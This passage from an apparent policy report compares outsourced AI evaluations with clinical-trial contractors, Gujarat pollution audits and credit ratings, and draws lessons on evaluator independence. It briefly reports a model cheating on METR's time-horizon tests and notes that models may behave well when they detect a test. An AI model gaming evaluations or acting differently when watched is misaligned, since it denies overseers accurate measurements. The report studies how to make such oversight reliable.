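Work that is easy to specify can still go badly if the contractor invents or mishandles the data. In December 2023, the European Medicines Agency recommended suspending a number of generic medicines because their makers had relied on studies by Synapse Labs, a contract research firm in Pune, India. Inspectors had found irregularities in its data and serious weaknesses in its records and computer systems. The studies were meant to show that a generic releases the same amount of active ingredient in the body as the original drug. Studies of this kind are some of the most standardised work in drug testing.

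A sponsor can easily check whether such a study is on time and complete, but checking whether the numbers are true requires looking at the records behind them. Because one contractor may work for many companies, a single failure can undermine the evidence for many products at once, much as the open internet connection in Irregular's test environments affected several AI developers.

Even when the data are honest, a sponsor can also bias a trial's result through the question it chooses to test, for instance by comparing its drug with a weak alternative. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 Cochrane review by Lundh and colleagues, found that studies sponsored by drug and device companies reached favourable results and conclusions more often than other studies did. Standard checks for bias in the studies' methods did not explain the difference.

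The review can't show whether outsourcing makes this better or worse, because it counted trials as industry-sponsored whether the company ran them itself or gave them to a CRO. But a contractor that follows a biased plan perfectly will still produce a biased result. Similarly, hiring a careful firm to run a safety benchmark won't help much if the developer chose one that its model was sure to pass.

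### Which AI evaluations travel well

A developer can safely contract out testing a model on a fixed set of biology questions, because it can write down the scoring rule and the budget, then rerun a sample to check the work. The same goes for repeating a known set of attacks on each new version of a model's safeguards.

METR's measurement of GPT-5.4 shows that a test can look routine when it isn't. A firm hired only to produce a time-horizon figure could have met its contract by delivering the first, inflated estimate without checking the runs for cheating. A contract could require the firm to read 200 transcripts, but it couldn't list in advance every kind of cheating to look for. Tracing a model's behaviour back to its training, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face incident, is even harder to specify in a contract.

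Outsiders can do open-ended work too. In the trials Azoulay studied, companies chose academic doctors from outside the firm when they wanted people to follow their own ideas. These doctors' careers depended more on publications and reputation than on the number of forms they completed. An AI evaluator who hopes to publish an important finding has a similar reason to investigate something odd. But Azoulay notes that academic doctors may neglect careful record-keeping, so companies still needed monitors. A developer could likewise give the investigation to outside researchers and the repetitive checking to a contractor or its own staff.

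A developer that bought all its testing might also lose the ability to judge it. The business scholar Clayton Christensen warned drug companies in 2012 that by outsourcing trials they were giving away skills they would need later. PharmExec replies that CROs have expanded relatively little into the drug companies' own business in 30 years. That makes a testing firm less likely to become a competitor, but a developer would still need enough skilled staff to recognise a bad report.

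Two main differences make clinical trials easier to contract out than AI evaluations. A trial follows a written protocol, and sponsors normally register its main measures publicly before it starts, so readers can see whether the sponsor reported what it planned to measure. Elicitation fits this model less well because good testers change their prompts and tools after seeing the first results. A developer could still register the question, the scoring rule and the conditions for stopping. For example, a rule to keep raising the budget until scores levelled off would prevent a tester from stopping at a convenient point.

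Regulators can also inspect a trial's raw data, so they don't need to rely on summaries from the sponsor or the CRO. In November 2003, two FDA inspectors examined another Ketek site, in Michigan, on a routine visit. The closest equivalent in AI evaluation is the full set of transcripts, and American developers decide whether a government tester sees them. Even the investigators OpenAI invited after the Hugging Face incident did not get a complete set.

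AI evaluations are easier to repeat exactly than clinical trials, because patients who have taken a drug can't take it for the first time again. A second evaluator can run the same test on a saved copy of a model, often within days. A developer that kept the copy and let a second firm rerun a random sample of the tests could catch much of the careless or invented work that regulators find in clinical trials by reading patients' charts.

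## Whether a paid checker reports the truth: evidence from auditing

Auditors often hide bad news about the companies that choose and pay them. In an experiment in India, a package of reforms stopped most of this concealment, although it is unclear which reform mattered most. The findings from studies of company accounts are more mixed, and one study suggests that an auditor with closer ties to a client may do a better job.

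A contract research organization reports to the drug company that hired it, while an auditor writes for outsiders such as regulators and investors. Auditing is therefore the better guide to whether an outside evaluator would report a finding an AI developer disliked.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to be audited every year. Each factory hires and pays a private audit firm. The firm's staff visit for about a day in each of three seasons, measure the pollutants in the waste water and chimney gases, and send their report to the factory and the state's pollution regulator.

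This system had formal safeguards. Audit teams needed technical qualifications and a new certificate every two years. No firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off firms that filed false reports. Even so, auditors and factories said that a report could cost as little as $200 to $300. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average, usually less than the cost of taking and analysing the samples, so some auditors had presumably measured nothing.

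Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system for two years. They took 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and put about half of them, chosen at random, under new rules:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor by lottery.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees ($900), enough to cover proper measurements and a small profit.
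- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the readings on unannounced visits, typically about ten days later.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The other factories kept the old rules. Near the end of the second year, the colleges also rechecked some of those factories, without having told the auditors that they might.

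The legal limit for particles in chimney gas was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93% of factories were within the limit, but the rechecks found 59% over it. Auditors reported readings between 75% and 100% of the limit for 73% of factories, while only 19% of the rechecks fell in that range. Many auditors had apparently made up a reading that would pass without attracting attention.

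The table covers all the pollutants in the final season. The last two rows are calculated from the others, on the assumption that auditors never reported a violation where there was none.

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, according to auditors | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| Readings within the limit, according to rechecks | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| Difference | 28.8 points | 5.4 points |
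| Share of violations that auditors reported | 35% | 86% |
| Chance that a reading reported as clean was really a violation | 34% | 8% |

Under the old rules, audits were of little use to the regulator. About 44% of readings exceeded the limit, so the regulator should have assumed about that chance of a violation before seeing an audit. A clean report should have lowered it only to 34%.

The share of violations that auditors reported, 35%, is a real measurement of the product in DeAngelo's formula. Two groups lowered it: auditors who never took a sample, and so found nothing, and auditors who found a violation and concealed it. The illustrative figure for an embedded evaluator under pressure was also 35%. The match is a coincidence, but it shows that the guess was not absurdly pessimistic.

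Auditors may not have caused the whole gap. They arranged their visits in advance, so a factory could run its filters properly for the day, much as an AI model may behave well when it detects a test. But factories under the new rules had more reason to prepare this way, and their gap was much smaller.

In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and these firms reported more violations where the new rules applied. Whether a firm told the truth therefore depended heavily on the terms of the job, and the new rules didn't work by attracting more honest firms.

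### What happened to the pollution

About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that pollution at factories under the new rules was 0.21 standard deviations lower on average (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty factories under the old rules accounted for part of the difference. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, it fell to between 0.11 and 0.14.

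The factories that polluted the most made the largest cuts, but the share of readings within the limit hardly rose. This fits how the regulator penalized factories. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in under 10% of cases when a reading was less than 1.5 times the limit, and in over 70% when a reading was more than ten times the limit. Honest audits therefore gave the worst polluters a strong reason to cut pollution, but a factory slightly over the limit could still expect little more than a letter.

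Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the cost of the new system at $1,300 per factory and the benefit of cleaner air and water at $7,300.

### Which change did the work

Raji and colleagues cite this experiment as evidence that auditors are more accurate when the audited firm doesn't pay them. The experiment can't show that, because it changed who paid the auditors at the same time as it introduced the lottery, the higher fee and the rechecks. The researchers had too few factories to test each change separately.

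When accuracy bonuses began in the second year, reported pollution under the new rules rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to its earlier trend. That suggests the bonuses helped, although something else might have changed at the same time. But auditors had already reported more pollution under the new rules in the first year, when nobody had specified a penalty for being wrong, so the bonuses can't explain the whole increase.

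The rechecks probably mattered too. Auditors became more accurate at factories under the old rules if one of their readings at such a factory had recently been rechecked, apparently because they realised that somebody might check their work there too. Duflo and colleagues call this evidence tentative.

The higher fee alone almost certainly wasn't enough to get auditors to take real measurements. It gave them about 21,000 rupees more per audit, but real measurements cost about 26,000 rupees more than invented ones. An auditor who expected no checks could have kept the extra money and gone on inventing numbers.

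Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts of the package depend on each other. If factories can still choose their auditor, auditors still benefit from a reputation for leniency, so rechecks do less good. If nobody rechecks the readings, a factory can secretly pay whichever auditor it is randomly assigned. An AI evaluator such as METR, which refuses developers' money but still needs them to invite it, has adopted only part of the package. We can't tell from the experiment how much that part achieves alone.

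Gujarat's old rules made factories change auditors every three years and threatened dishonest audit firms with losing their certificates. These measures weren't enough, since auditors still reported only about a third of violations. Threatening to punish false reports has little effect if nobody checks whether the reports are true.

### Employees or outsiders for internal audit

The Gujarat experiment compared outsiders working under different rules. The closest parallel for comparing employees with outsiders is internal audit, in which a company checks its own accounts, operations and controls, mainly for its managers. The company can use its own employees or hire an outside firm, usually an accounting firm. An AI developer has the same choice when it wants information about its own model.

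Widener and Selto (1999) asked American companies how many of their internal audit hours they outsourced, and 83 gave usable answers. Reed (2002), summarizing the study, explains that companies kept more of the work in house when it required company-specific knowledge and when they needed a lot of auditing. Finance chiefs who kept the work in house valued it as a way to build knowledge and train managers. Those who outsourced it said they trusted confidentiality agreements and wanted expertise they lacked, including knowledge of foreign languages and cultures.

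Speklé, van Elten and Kruis (2005), in *Sourcing of Internal Auditing*, repeated the survey with 66 Dutch companies and got much the same result. On average, these companies bought 16% of their internal audit hours from outsiders. Thirty-two bought none, four bought all, and 30 used both employees and outsiders. According to the statistical model, when the work needed little company-specific knowledge, a company with a small volume of auditing would buy about 53% of the hours and one with a large volume about 21%. When the work needed a lot of company-specific knowledge, both would buy almost none.

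These results support two predictions of transaction cost economics. But neither study found that uncertainty affected the choice, alone or in combination with specific assets. This counts against deciding which AI tests to outsource by multiplying uncertainty by asset specificity, as in Tadelis and Williamson's model. Speklé and colleagues had expected this result, partly because senior managers seldom know enough about auditing to supervise an employee better than a contractor. Companies can also keep the core of the work in house and buy help when demand unexpectedly rises. An AI developer's managers may be better judges of its testers' work, in which case uncertainty could affect their choice more.

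Both studies are small, and only about one in seven of the companies approached gave a usable answer. Among the 30 Dutch companies that used both employees and outsiders, the model explained only 22% of the differences in how much they outsourced, compared with 65% in the full sample. The causation may also run the other way, since a company with its own audit department may come to do more company-specific audits. Neither study measured how well the auditors did their work.

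In theory, outsiders might try harder than employees. Speklé and colleagues describe an economic model in which an accounting firm can be sued for missing a fault, while an employee can't be made to pay anything comparable. The legal protection that Brundage and colleagues want for AI auditors would reduce this pressure, except on careless auditors.

### A close tie that may have helped

Until 2002, American companies could buy internal auditing from the same firm that audited their published accounts. The extra fees might have made the firm afraid to upset its client, but the extra work might also have taught it where to look for problems.

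Prawitt, Sharp and Wood (2012), in *Internal Audit Outsourcing and the Risk of Misleading or Fraudulent Financial Reporting*, compared companies that outsourced their internal audits with others. An early version of the study covered 166 listed companies between 2000 and 2002, according to CFO, a magazine for finance executives. It estimated the risk of misleading accounts from signs such as how likely companies were to be sued or to have to correct their figures.

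Companies that gave internal auditing to their external auditor had a lower risk of misleading or fraudulent financial reporting than those that kept it in house or gave it to a different outside firm. If outside status explained the lower risk, companies that used a different outside firm should have done just as well. Prawitt and colleagues think the difference came from the external auditor's deeper knowledge of the client.

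This study is the best evidence here against the idea that closeness inevitably corrupts a checker, but it isn't conclusive. The companies chose their own arrangements, and well-run companies may have been more likely to choose this one. The study also measured the risk of false accounts, which isn't the same as catching fraud. Richard Chambers, then president of the Institute of Internal Auditors, told CFO that the study ignored much of what internal auditors do, such as looking for operational and strategic risks.

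For AI, the result modestly supports letting an outside evaluator help with a developer's own testing and then report publicly on the same models. Readers might still distrust such a report. Research that Lowe and Geiger describe suggests that people would trust an accounting firm's independence more if it had to use different staff for the two jobs. But separating the staff would probably lose some of the shared knowledge unless the two teams talked.

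### Enron and the limits on consulting

The American energy company Enron overstated its profits by $1.5 billion. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, also sold it consulting services, and many people believe Andersen failed to stop the false accounting because it feared losing such a lucrative client. Both companies collapsed. *The Unintended Consequences of the Frequency of PCAOB Inspection* recounts that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 then ended more than 50 years in which American auditors had regulated themselves.

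The Sarbanes-Oxley Act restricted what else auditors could sell to the companies they audited, and banned them from doing those companies' internal auditing. It required the partner in charge of an audit to change periodically. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect audit firms, every year or every three years depending on how many listed clients they have. But companies still hire and pay their auditors.

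Most of the research that Raji and colleagues collected supports the limits on consulting. One study found that auditors did worse work for clients willing to buy other services from them in future. Another found that car emissions stations with more to sell to drivers were more likely to pass cars that should have failed. Pay consultants that sold a company other services also recommended higher salaries for its chief executive. But one study found that the prospect of selling other services did not affect the quality of experts' reports for companies facing a takeover, although it could make ordinary audits worse.

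The finding about future sales matters for AI because rules that cover only past payments would not address it. The AI Evaluator Forum wants developers to do no other significant business with their evaluators. To be effective, that condition would also have to cover business an evaluator hopes to win.

### Changing auditors and inspecting them

After Enron collapsed, three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, told Congress that companies should have to change audit firms regularly. Duflo and colleagues note that Congress didn't adopt the idea.

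Changing only the lead partner, as the Act requires, seems to help little. One study that Raji and colleagues cite found few improvements, although companies corrected past accounts more often in the two years after a change, which suggests that the new partner noticed old mistakes. Other research finds that audits improve when the team knows the client well. In Gujarat, changing firms every three years did not prevent widespread false reporting, presumably because the factory also chose and paid the new auditor. Frequently changing AI evaluators might do just as little for honesty if the developer chose each new one.

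The evidence for inspecting auditors is better. Raji and colleagues cite research showing that auditors the board could inspect did better work than those it wasn't allowed to inspect, who were mostly abroad. Another study found that inspections improved audit quality by driving weaker auditors out of the market. Investors have reacted more strongly to earnings announcements since public oversight began, which suggests that they find the figures more credible. None of this comes from a randomised experiment, but it agrees with the signs that rechecks helped in Gujarat.

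Inspectors can also relax their standards. The oversight board saw continued improvement in its 2025 inspections (Bramwell, 2026, *Audit Deficiency Rates Getting Better, PCAOB Says*). In September 2026, the board voted to ease its rules on how audit firms control the quality of their own work (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB relaxes QC 1000 quality control standard*). Its chair had already outlined plans to overhaul the inspections themselves (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB chair plans to overhaul inspections*). Such changes make results harder to compare over time, because inspectors may find fewer faults either when audits improve or when inspections become gentler. A supervisor of AI auditors, such as the one Brundage and colleagues propose, would face the same problem.

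### Applying the lessons to AI

Rechecking worked in Gujarat because there was a right answer. The auditor and the engineering college measured the same pollutant at the same outlet with the same method. But two honest AI evaluators can get very different results because one may be better at elicitation or have a larger budget, so a higher score from the second evaluator doesn't prove that the first cheated.

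This also makes the developer's choice of evaluator more important. A Gujarat factory that wanted a false report had to find a dishonest auditor, but an AI developer can pick an honest evaluator whose methods are weak. Raji and colleagues warn that companies shop around for auditors when there is no common standard. Assigning qualified evaluators by lottery would stop developers from shopping around, even before anyone agreed on what a correct report is.

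A lottery needs enough qualified evaluators, however. In Gujarat, 42 audit firms were working in the first year, and more firms wanted to join the new scheme than it could use. Only two or three organisations might be qualified to test a model's knowledge of biological weapons. A lottery would still prevent the developer from always using the most lenient one, but the developer might have to explain its systems to a new team each time. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where learning about a client is expensive. That would suit embedded evaluators, as long as somebody other than the developer assigned them. Annual lotteries would work better for standard tests that need little knowledge of the company.

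Paying AI evaluators for accuracy, as auditors were paid in Gujarat, could backfire. An evaluator whose bonus depended on matching a second evaluator's result would lose money by finding a danger the second one missed. Rewarding dangerous findings that others can reproduce would be better. When an evaluator finds nothing, a checker could at least confirm that it used the promised budget, ran the tests it described and scored them properly. Raji and colleagues cite a Belgian study in which more rule-based procedures reduced auditing errors and increased independence, but they also warn that very detailed standards can encourage box-ticking.

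AI evaluators write few reports, so occasional rechecks would worry them less than they worried Gujarat's auditors. If an audit team inspects 15 factories, the most Gujarat allows, and each inspection has a one in five chance of being rechecked, the team has a 96% chance of at least one recheck. At the same rate, an AI evaluator that wrote three reports a year would have only a 49% chance. To reach 96%, about two thirds of its reports would need rechecking. Rerunning a random sample of the tests in every report would avoid this problem.

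Rechecking can't force a developer to let evaluators in. About 30% of the Gujarat factories failed to submit an audit in the first year of the new rules, even though the law allowed the regulator to close them for it. The share was similar under the old system, and the dirtiest factories may have been the most likely not to submit. Even evaluators who get in may see only what managers want them to see. Raji and colleagues cite an analysis of audits in which the accounting firm PwC missed several major violations, partly because managers had screened the documents and interviews beforehand.

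Reputation offers some protection where the law doesn't. Duflo and colleagues mention evidence that more accurate auditors could charge higher prices even in Gujarat's corrupt market. They expect reputation to matter more in a market with few auditors. AI evaluation is such a market. But they add that American experience shows reputation isn't enough without regulation.

The auditors that AI companies are hiring under the White House accord will work on terms much like Gujarat's old ones, because the companies will choose and presumably pay them. The companies could improve on those terms without waiting for a law by letting an outside body pick a second evaluator to rerun part of each auditor's work. The auditor would be told in advance that this would happen, but not which part would be rerun.

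## What payment, competition and inside information did to credit ratings

A credit rating, unlike a pollution reading, is a forecast, and years may pass before anyone knows whether it was right. Honest raters can disagree, as honest evaluators can in many AI evaluations. The history of ratings suggests that letting a seller choose its rater can inflate results even if every rater is honest, and that giving other raters the same data achieves little when nobody pays them to use it. Researchers still disagree about whether competition between raters makes ratings worse.

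### Who pays for a rating

A credit rating agency estimates how likely a bond's issuer (the company borrowing the money) is to default, or fail to repay, and how much investors would then recover. It expresses its opinion as a grade from AAA down to D, with BBB and above counting as investment grade. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, explain that many pension funds are allowed to hold only investment-grade bonds, and that banks and insurers may need different amounts of capital depending on the grade. An issuer whose bond is rated just below investment grade therefore loses many possible buyers.

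Investors originally paid for ratings. This became difficult once photocopying was cheap, because subscribers could easily share the ratings with others. Moody's began charging issuers in 1970, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed in July 1974. Under this "issuer-pays" arrangement, investors get ratings free, but the agency's income comes from customers who want high grades. By 2008, S&P was charging companies up to 0.0425% of the amount borrowed for most transactions, with a minimum of $67,500, so a $500 million bond could bring in $212,500.

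For four years, Moody's charged issuers for bond ratings while S&P, the other main agency, charged investors. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) used this period to measure the effect of payment. Moody's gave the same bonds higher ratings than S&P did. After S&P began charging issuers too, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. Because the study compared two ratings of each bond, a general improvement in borrowers' finances can't explain the change.

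Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2011) studied bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. In a summary of the work, they put the average rise in S&P's ratings at about a fifth of a rating category, which saved the typical issuer roughly $51,000 a year in interest. S&P raised its ratings only for bonds that probably earned it higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a higher rating.

S&P may also have learned more about issuers after the 1974 switch. Becker and Milbourn note that agencies use a company's private information only if the company pays them. But better information should have lowered some ratings and raised others, and there is no obvious reason it would have raised mainly the ratings of bonds with large fees. Payment is the more likely cause of the higher ratings, though its effect on these fairly simple bonds was modest.

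Charging the people who use ratings doesn't guarantee honest ratings either. *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (Fazeli, 2020) found that Egan-Jones, an agency paid by investors, tended to upgrade bonds that offered higher interest. Investors whose rules require good ratings may want a risky, profitable bond to be rated well. Users of AI evaluations could have similar motives. For example, a company that may deploy only models with a clean report has a reason to hope that the most capable model gets a clean report.

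### How honest ratings become biased

Issuers can also ask several agencies for a rating and publish only the best one, a practice called ratings shopping. *Did Asset Complexity Trigger Ratings Bias?* (Skreta and Veldkamp, 2009) shows that this inflates published ratings even if no agency is biased.

Suppose a bond deserves a score of 70 out of 100. Each agency is equally likely to give it 60, 70 or 80, so its scores are right on average, and the agencies' errors are independent. If the issuer consults three agencies, there are 27 equally likely combinations of scores. The highest score is 80 in 19 of them, 70 in seven and 60 in one. An issuer that publishes the highest score will therefore publish 76.7 on average.

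The right-hand column of this table repeats the calculation for a simpler bond, which each agency scores at 69, 70 or 71.

| Agencies consulted | Average published score, complex bond | Average published score, simple bond |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0 | 70.0 |
| 2 | 74.4 | 70.4 |
| 3 | 76.7 | 70.7 |
| 5 | 78.6 | 70.9 |

Issuers had been paying for ratings since the 1970s, but ratings did not become greatly inflated until the 2000s. Skreta and Veldkamp attribute the delay to complexity. Investors pay more when they are less uncertain, which gives the issuer a reason to publish every rating. Suppose investors mark a bond down by 2 points if they see one rating instead of three. For the simple bond, publishing only the best of three gains the issuer 0.7 points and costs 2, so the issuer does better to publish them all. For the complex bond, it gains 6.7 points and still costs 2. In this example,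 the issuer gains from shopping for ratings once the agencies' errors exceed 3 points.

Investors who understood this could subtract the 6.7 points themselves. Ratings shopping misleads investors when they still think the bonds are simple, as they might have while complex securities were spreading. Sales of one complex type grew from under $10 billion in 2000 to nearly $200 billion in 2006.

An AI developer that wants to show its model is safe would look for the lowest estimate of danger. Checking evaluators for honesty would not prevent a biased result, because the bias comes from the developer choosing which estimate to use.

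Developers could evade the obvious remedy, a rule that they publish every evaluation. Skreta and Veldkamp point out two ways around such a rule for bonds. The issuer can ask for informal advice before requesting a rating, or make a tiny change to the security so that a bad rating no longer applies to it. A developer could likewise describe a trial run as a conversation, or retrain the model slightly and say that the bad report concerned an older checkpoint. To prevent this, developers would have to name their evaluators publicly before giving them access to the model, and let them report on every checkpoint they tested.

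### Adjustments to the agency's own model

The worst failures involved collateralized debt obligations, or CDOs. A CDO is a pool of loans or bonds whose income the seller divides into slices. Owners of the top slice get their money first, so an agency can rate that slice AAA even if much of the pool is risky. The agency's computer model estimates how large the AAA slice can safely be.

*Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang, 2012) examined 916 CDOs and found that a leading agency had often approved a larger AAA slice than its main model implied. The CDOs with the largest increases over the model's figure later suffered the most severe downgrades.

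An earlier draft of the study, Griffin and Tang (2009), found that the additions averaged 12.1 percentage points of the whole CDO and were largest for the deals that looked worst in the model. For the fifth of CDOs with the smallest AAA slices, the AAA slice was 42.6% of the CDO under the model, and the agency added 26.8 points. On a $500 million CDO, that would have turned $134 million of lower-rated debt into AAA debt. The fifth with the largest AAA slices under the model received almost no addition. The draft estimated that the AAA slices would have been rated BBB on average if the agency had followed its model and its own default standards.

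The later downgrades of the CDOs with large additions suggest that the analysts' judgement made the ratings less accurate. Agencies may have good reasons to overrule a model, since it can miss things that an experienced analyst would notice, but if that explained these additions, the CDOs should have held up as well as the others. The downgrades don't prove that anyone knowingly inflated a rating. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the agencies, reviewed more than two million emails and found only a few embarrassing ones, including an analyst's joke about rating deals structured by cows.

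CDO sellers could also use the agencies' software for free, so they often knew what the rating model would produce before they asked for a rating. If they couldn't agree with an agency, they could pay a small fee to end the contract and try another. An AI developer can prepare in the same way for any test whose tasks and scoring are public, which is a reason for evaluators to keep some tasks private.

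Griffin and Tang could detect the additions only because they had both the model's output and the final rating. AI evaluators make similar adjustments when they decide that a success was cheating or that a broken task caused a failure. They should publish their figures from before and after these adjustments, as METR did for GPT-5.4. Over many evaluations, outsiders could then check whether the adjustments tended to favour the client.

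Some economists still defend issuer-pays. The Progressive Policy Institute's *Credit Rating Agencies Sending a Clear Signal* (2020) argues that it produces a stronger and less biased signal than the alternatives, and notes that securities with higher ratings defaulted less often over ten years, even among CDOs and mortgage securities from the crisis. That shows the agencies ranked the securities roughly correctly. But if an agency raised every grade by two steps, the ranking would stay the same, and a pension fund that could buy only investment-grade bonds would end up with some that should have been rated below investment grade. AI developers' safety frameworks also depend on thresholds, so an evaluator that correctly ranks two models could still wrongly report that both are below the threshold.

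### Competition between agencies

Politicians and regulators hoped that more competition would improve ratings. Becker and Milbourn tested this by studying the growth of Fitch, the third-largest agency. In the median industry, Fitch's share of corporate bond ratings rose from under 10% in 1997 to about a third in 2007, but it grew much faster in some industries than in others. Its average share rose from 17% in the late 1990s to 42% in the early 2000s in real estate, but only from 12% to 15% in transport. Becker and Milbourn could therefore check whether Moody's and S&P changed their ratings more in the industries where Fitch had become a serious rival.

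The researchers found that ratings rose as competition from Fitch increased. When Fitch's market share was 14 percentage points higher, about one company in five had a rating one step higher than expected, or one in nine after the researchers allowed for differences between companies. The ratings also became worse at predicting default. In one calculation, when competition was weak, companies rated below investment grade were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as investment-grade companies, but only 2.2 times as likely when competition was strong.

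Shopping is an unlikely explanation, because Moody's and S&P rate nearly all corporate bonds sold publicly in the United States whether or not the issuer pays. Becker and Milbourn think competition reduced the future profits an agency could expect from a good reputation, which gave it less reason to protect that reputation. The same reasoning led DeAngelo to trust large audit firms more than small ones.

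Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) later disputed this finding. In *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, they also used Fitch's market share, but found no relation between it and ratings after controlling for hidden differences between industries. The disagreement is about whether Fitch caused ratings to rise or happened to grow in industries where ratings would have been higher anyway. Becker and Milbourn had tried to rule out the second possibility, partly by predicting Fitch's growth from its position in 1995, but Bae and colleagues evidently thought this was not enough.

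Research on governments' credit ratings doesn't settle how competition affects them. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality?* finds that, between 2000 and 2016, Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share, but lower ones after a smaller agency, DBRS, did. The effect may depend on who the competitor is. On this evidence, it would be wrong either to count on competition to make AI evaluators more accurate or to restrict their number for fear of inflated results.

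The signs that agencies responded to one another are clearer for CDOs. *Rating Shopping or Catering?* found that an agency adjusted its model's results upward when a competitor's assumptions were more lenient. Investors paid more for AAA slices rated by both Moody's and S&P, yet these slices defaulted more often than those rated by only one. Shopping alone would have produced the opposite pattern, since an issuer with two AAA ratings has less need to hide anything.

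This weakens the case for having several evaluators at each AI developer, as the AI Evaluator Forum recommends. The benefit of a second evaluator depends on each deciding independently what to report. They may not do so if they are competing for the developer's next contract and know how strict the other is being. To keep their decisions independent, each could submit its findings to a third party before seeing the other's.

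More competition among evaluators would make it easier for a developer to replace a strict one, although an evaluator would be more independent if there were more developers.

### Private information and unhired agencies

Rating agencies have often known things about a company that its investors didn't. In October 2000, an SEC rule called Regulation FD (for "fair disclosure") stopped listed companies from giving important news privately to favoured analysts and investors, but it exempted disclosures to agencies that published their ratings. A 2005 study by Jorion, Liu and Shi found that share prices reacted more strongly to rating changes after the rule took effect. The agencies' access may have made their ratings more informative, or the ratings may have seemed more informative because other analysts now knew less.

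After the financial crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 ordered the SEC to remove the exemption, which it did that October. Companies could still share secrets with an agency that agreed to keep them confidential, so the repeal is a poor test of what happens when evaluators lose access. The agencies are a precedent for an AI evaluator that sees confidential material and publishes only its conclusion, but they overrated CDOs even though they had the sellers' private data.

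The SEC had meanwhile tried spreading private information more widely. The issuer of a CDO could prevent an unwanted rating by withholding the data, whereas an issuer of corporate bonds can't, because an agency can work from the company's public accounts. In 2009, the SEC amended Rule 17g-5 to give other agencies the same data as the one the issuer had hired. Kane (2020), then director of the SEC's Office of Credit Ratings, explains in *The SEC’s Office of Credit Ratings and NRSRO Regulation* (an NRSRO is a rating agency registered with the SEC) that the SEC wanted these other agencies to publish unsolicited ratings, which might expose a rating that the issuer's money had influenced.

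The Federal Register's *Amendments to Rules for Nationally Recognized Statistical Rating Organizations* (2019) describes how the programme works. The hired agency keeps a password-protected website that lists, in date order, each CDO or similar product it is starting to rate and where to find the seller's data. Any other registered agency can use the website for free once it has filed a certificate with the SEC.

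The programme seems to have disappointed the SEC. Commenters suggested it was not achieving its goals, and in 2019 the SEC told its staff to examine whether it worked. Kane did not say how many unsolicited ratings the programme had produced, so it is unclear how far it fell short.

Agencies had little incentive to use the data. In its certificate, an agency had to promise to use the data only for ratings and to keep it confidential. If it looked at ten or more products in a year, it also had to rate at least 10% of them. An agency that looked at the data on 50 CDOs would have had to rate five and keep those ratings up to date, without a fee from the issuers. A harsh rating might also have lost it future work from the same sellers. Kane asked whether agencies should be able to use the data for commentaries instead, which would presumably be cheaper to produce.

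A similar rule for AI would give other qualified evaluators the transcripts and documents that the hired one received. It would probably fail too if it didn't fund those evaluators, because just reading the records can be expensive, as it was in the Hugging Face investigation.

AI has better prospects in one respect, because some evaluators don't depend on fees from developers. Non-profits, academics and government testers can benefit from publishing a finding that the hired evaluator missed. But sharing data with the hired evaluator's rivals gives more people a chance to leak it. A rule requiring such sharing could start with test results and transcripts, which others need in order to check the work, and leave out details of how the developer trains its models.

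### The plan to assign raters

In 2010, the US Senate voted for a more direct solution, an amendment from Senator Al Franken. A board would have chosen the agency that gave each CDO or similar product its first rating. Sellers could no longer have picked a lenient agency, so agencies would have had less reason to please them.

The final Dodd-Frank Act required the SEC to study the idea, then set up such a system only as it judged necessary or appropriate. According to a summary by the law firm Orrick, the SEC's study, released on 18 December 2012, compared three options: assigning agencies, changing the Rule 17g-5 programme, and paying agencies in ways that rewarded accuracy. The SEC recommended a roundtable for supporters and critics to discuss the options, and did not choose one itself. It held the roundtable in May 2013 but did not create an assignment system. In 2020, Kane reported that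 an advisory subcommittee was considering other ways of paying agencies.

Congress had left the decision to the SEC, so continued disagreement was enough to defeat the proposal and keep the existing system. Nobody had to show that the proposal would not work. A legislature that wants somebody other than the developer to assign AI evaluators would do better to require it in the law, with a starting date.

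To give more work to better agencies, an assigning board would also have had to measure their accuracy, which would have been difficult because issuers often get a first rating ten or even twenty years before a bond matures. Assigning qualified agencies at random, as the Gujarat researchers did with auditors, avoids that problem but gives agencies no reward for being accurate.

### What AI evaluators lack

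Bond issuers need ratings because many investors can't buy unrated bonds. An issuer can reject one strict agency, but rejecting them all would be expensive. An American AI developer, by contrast, can usually release a model with no outside evaluation, so if all evaluators became stricter, some developers might stop inviting them. A law requiring outside tests would mean developers could no longer release models untested, but it would also make a favourable result more valuable, and so increase the temptation to look for a lenient evaluator.

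AI evaluators do have one advantage over rating agencies. Others can rerun their tests on a saved copy of the model and can discover a serious underestimate without waiting years.

Small biases would be much harder to detect in AI evaluations. Researchers could show that payment raised agencies' ratings by a fifth of a category because agencies rate so many bonds. If two AI evaluators graded models on a similar scale, and the gap between their grades had a standard deviation of one category, a researcher would need about 200 models graded by both to have an 80% chance of detecting a bias of that size. The few frontier developers would take many years to release that many, so evaluators would have to prove their accuracy on models with planted faults.

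## How developers and evaluators bargain over access and publication

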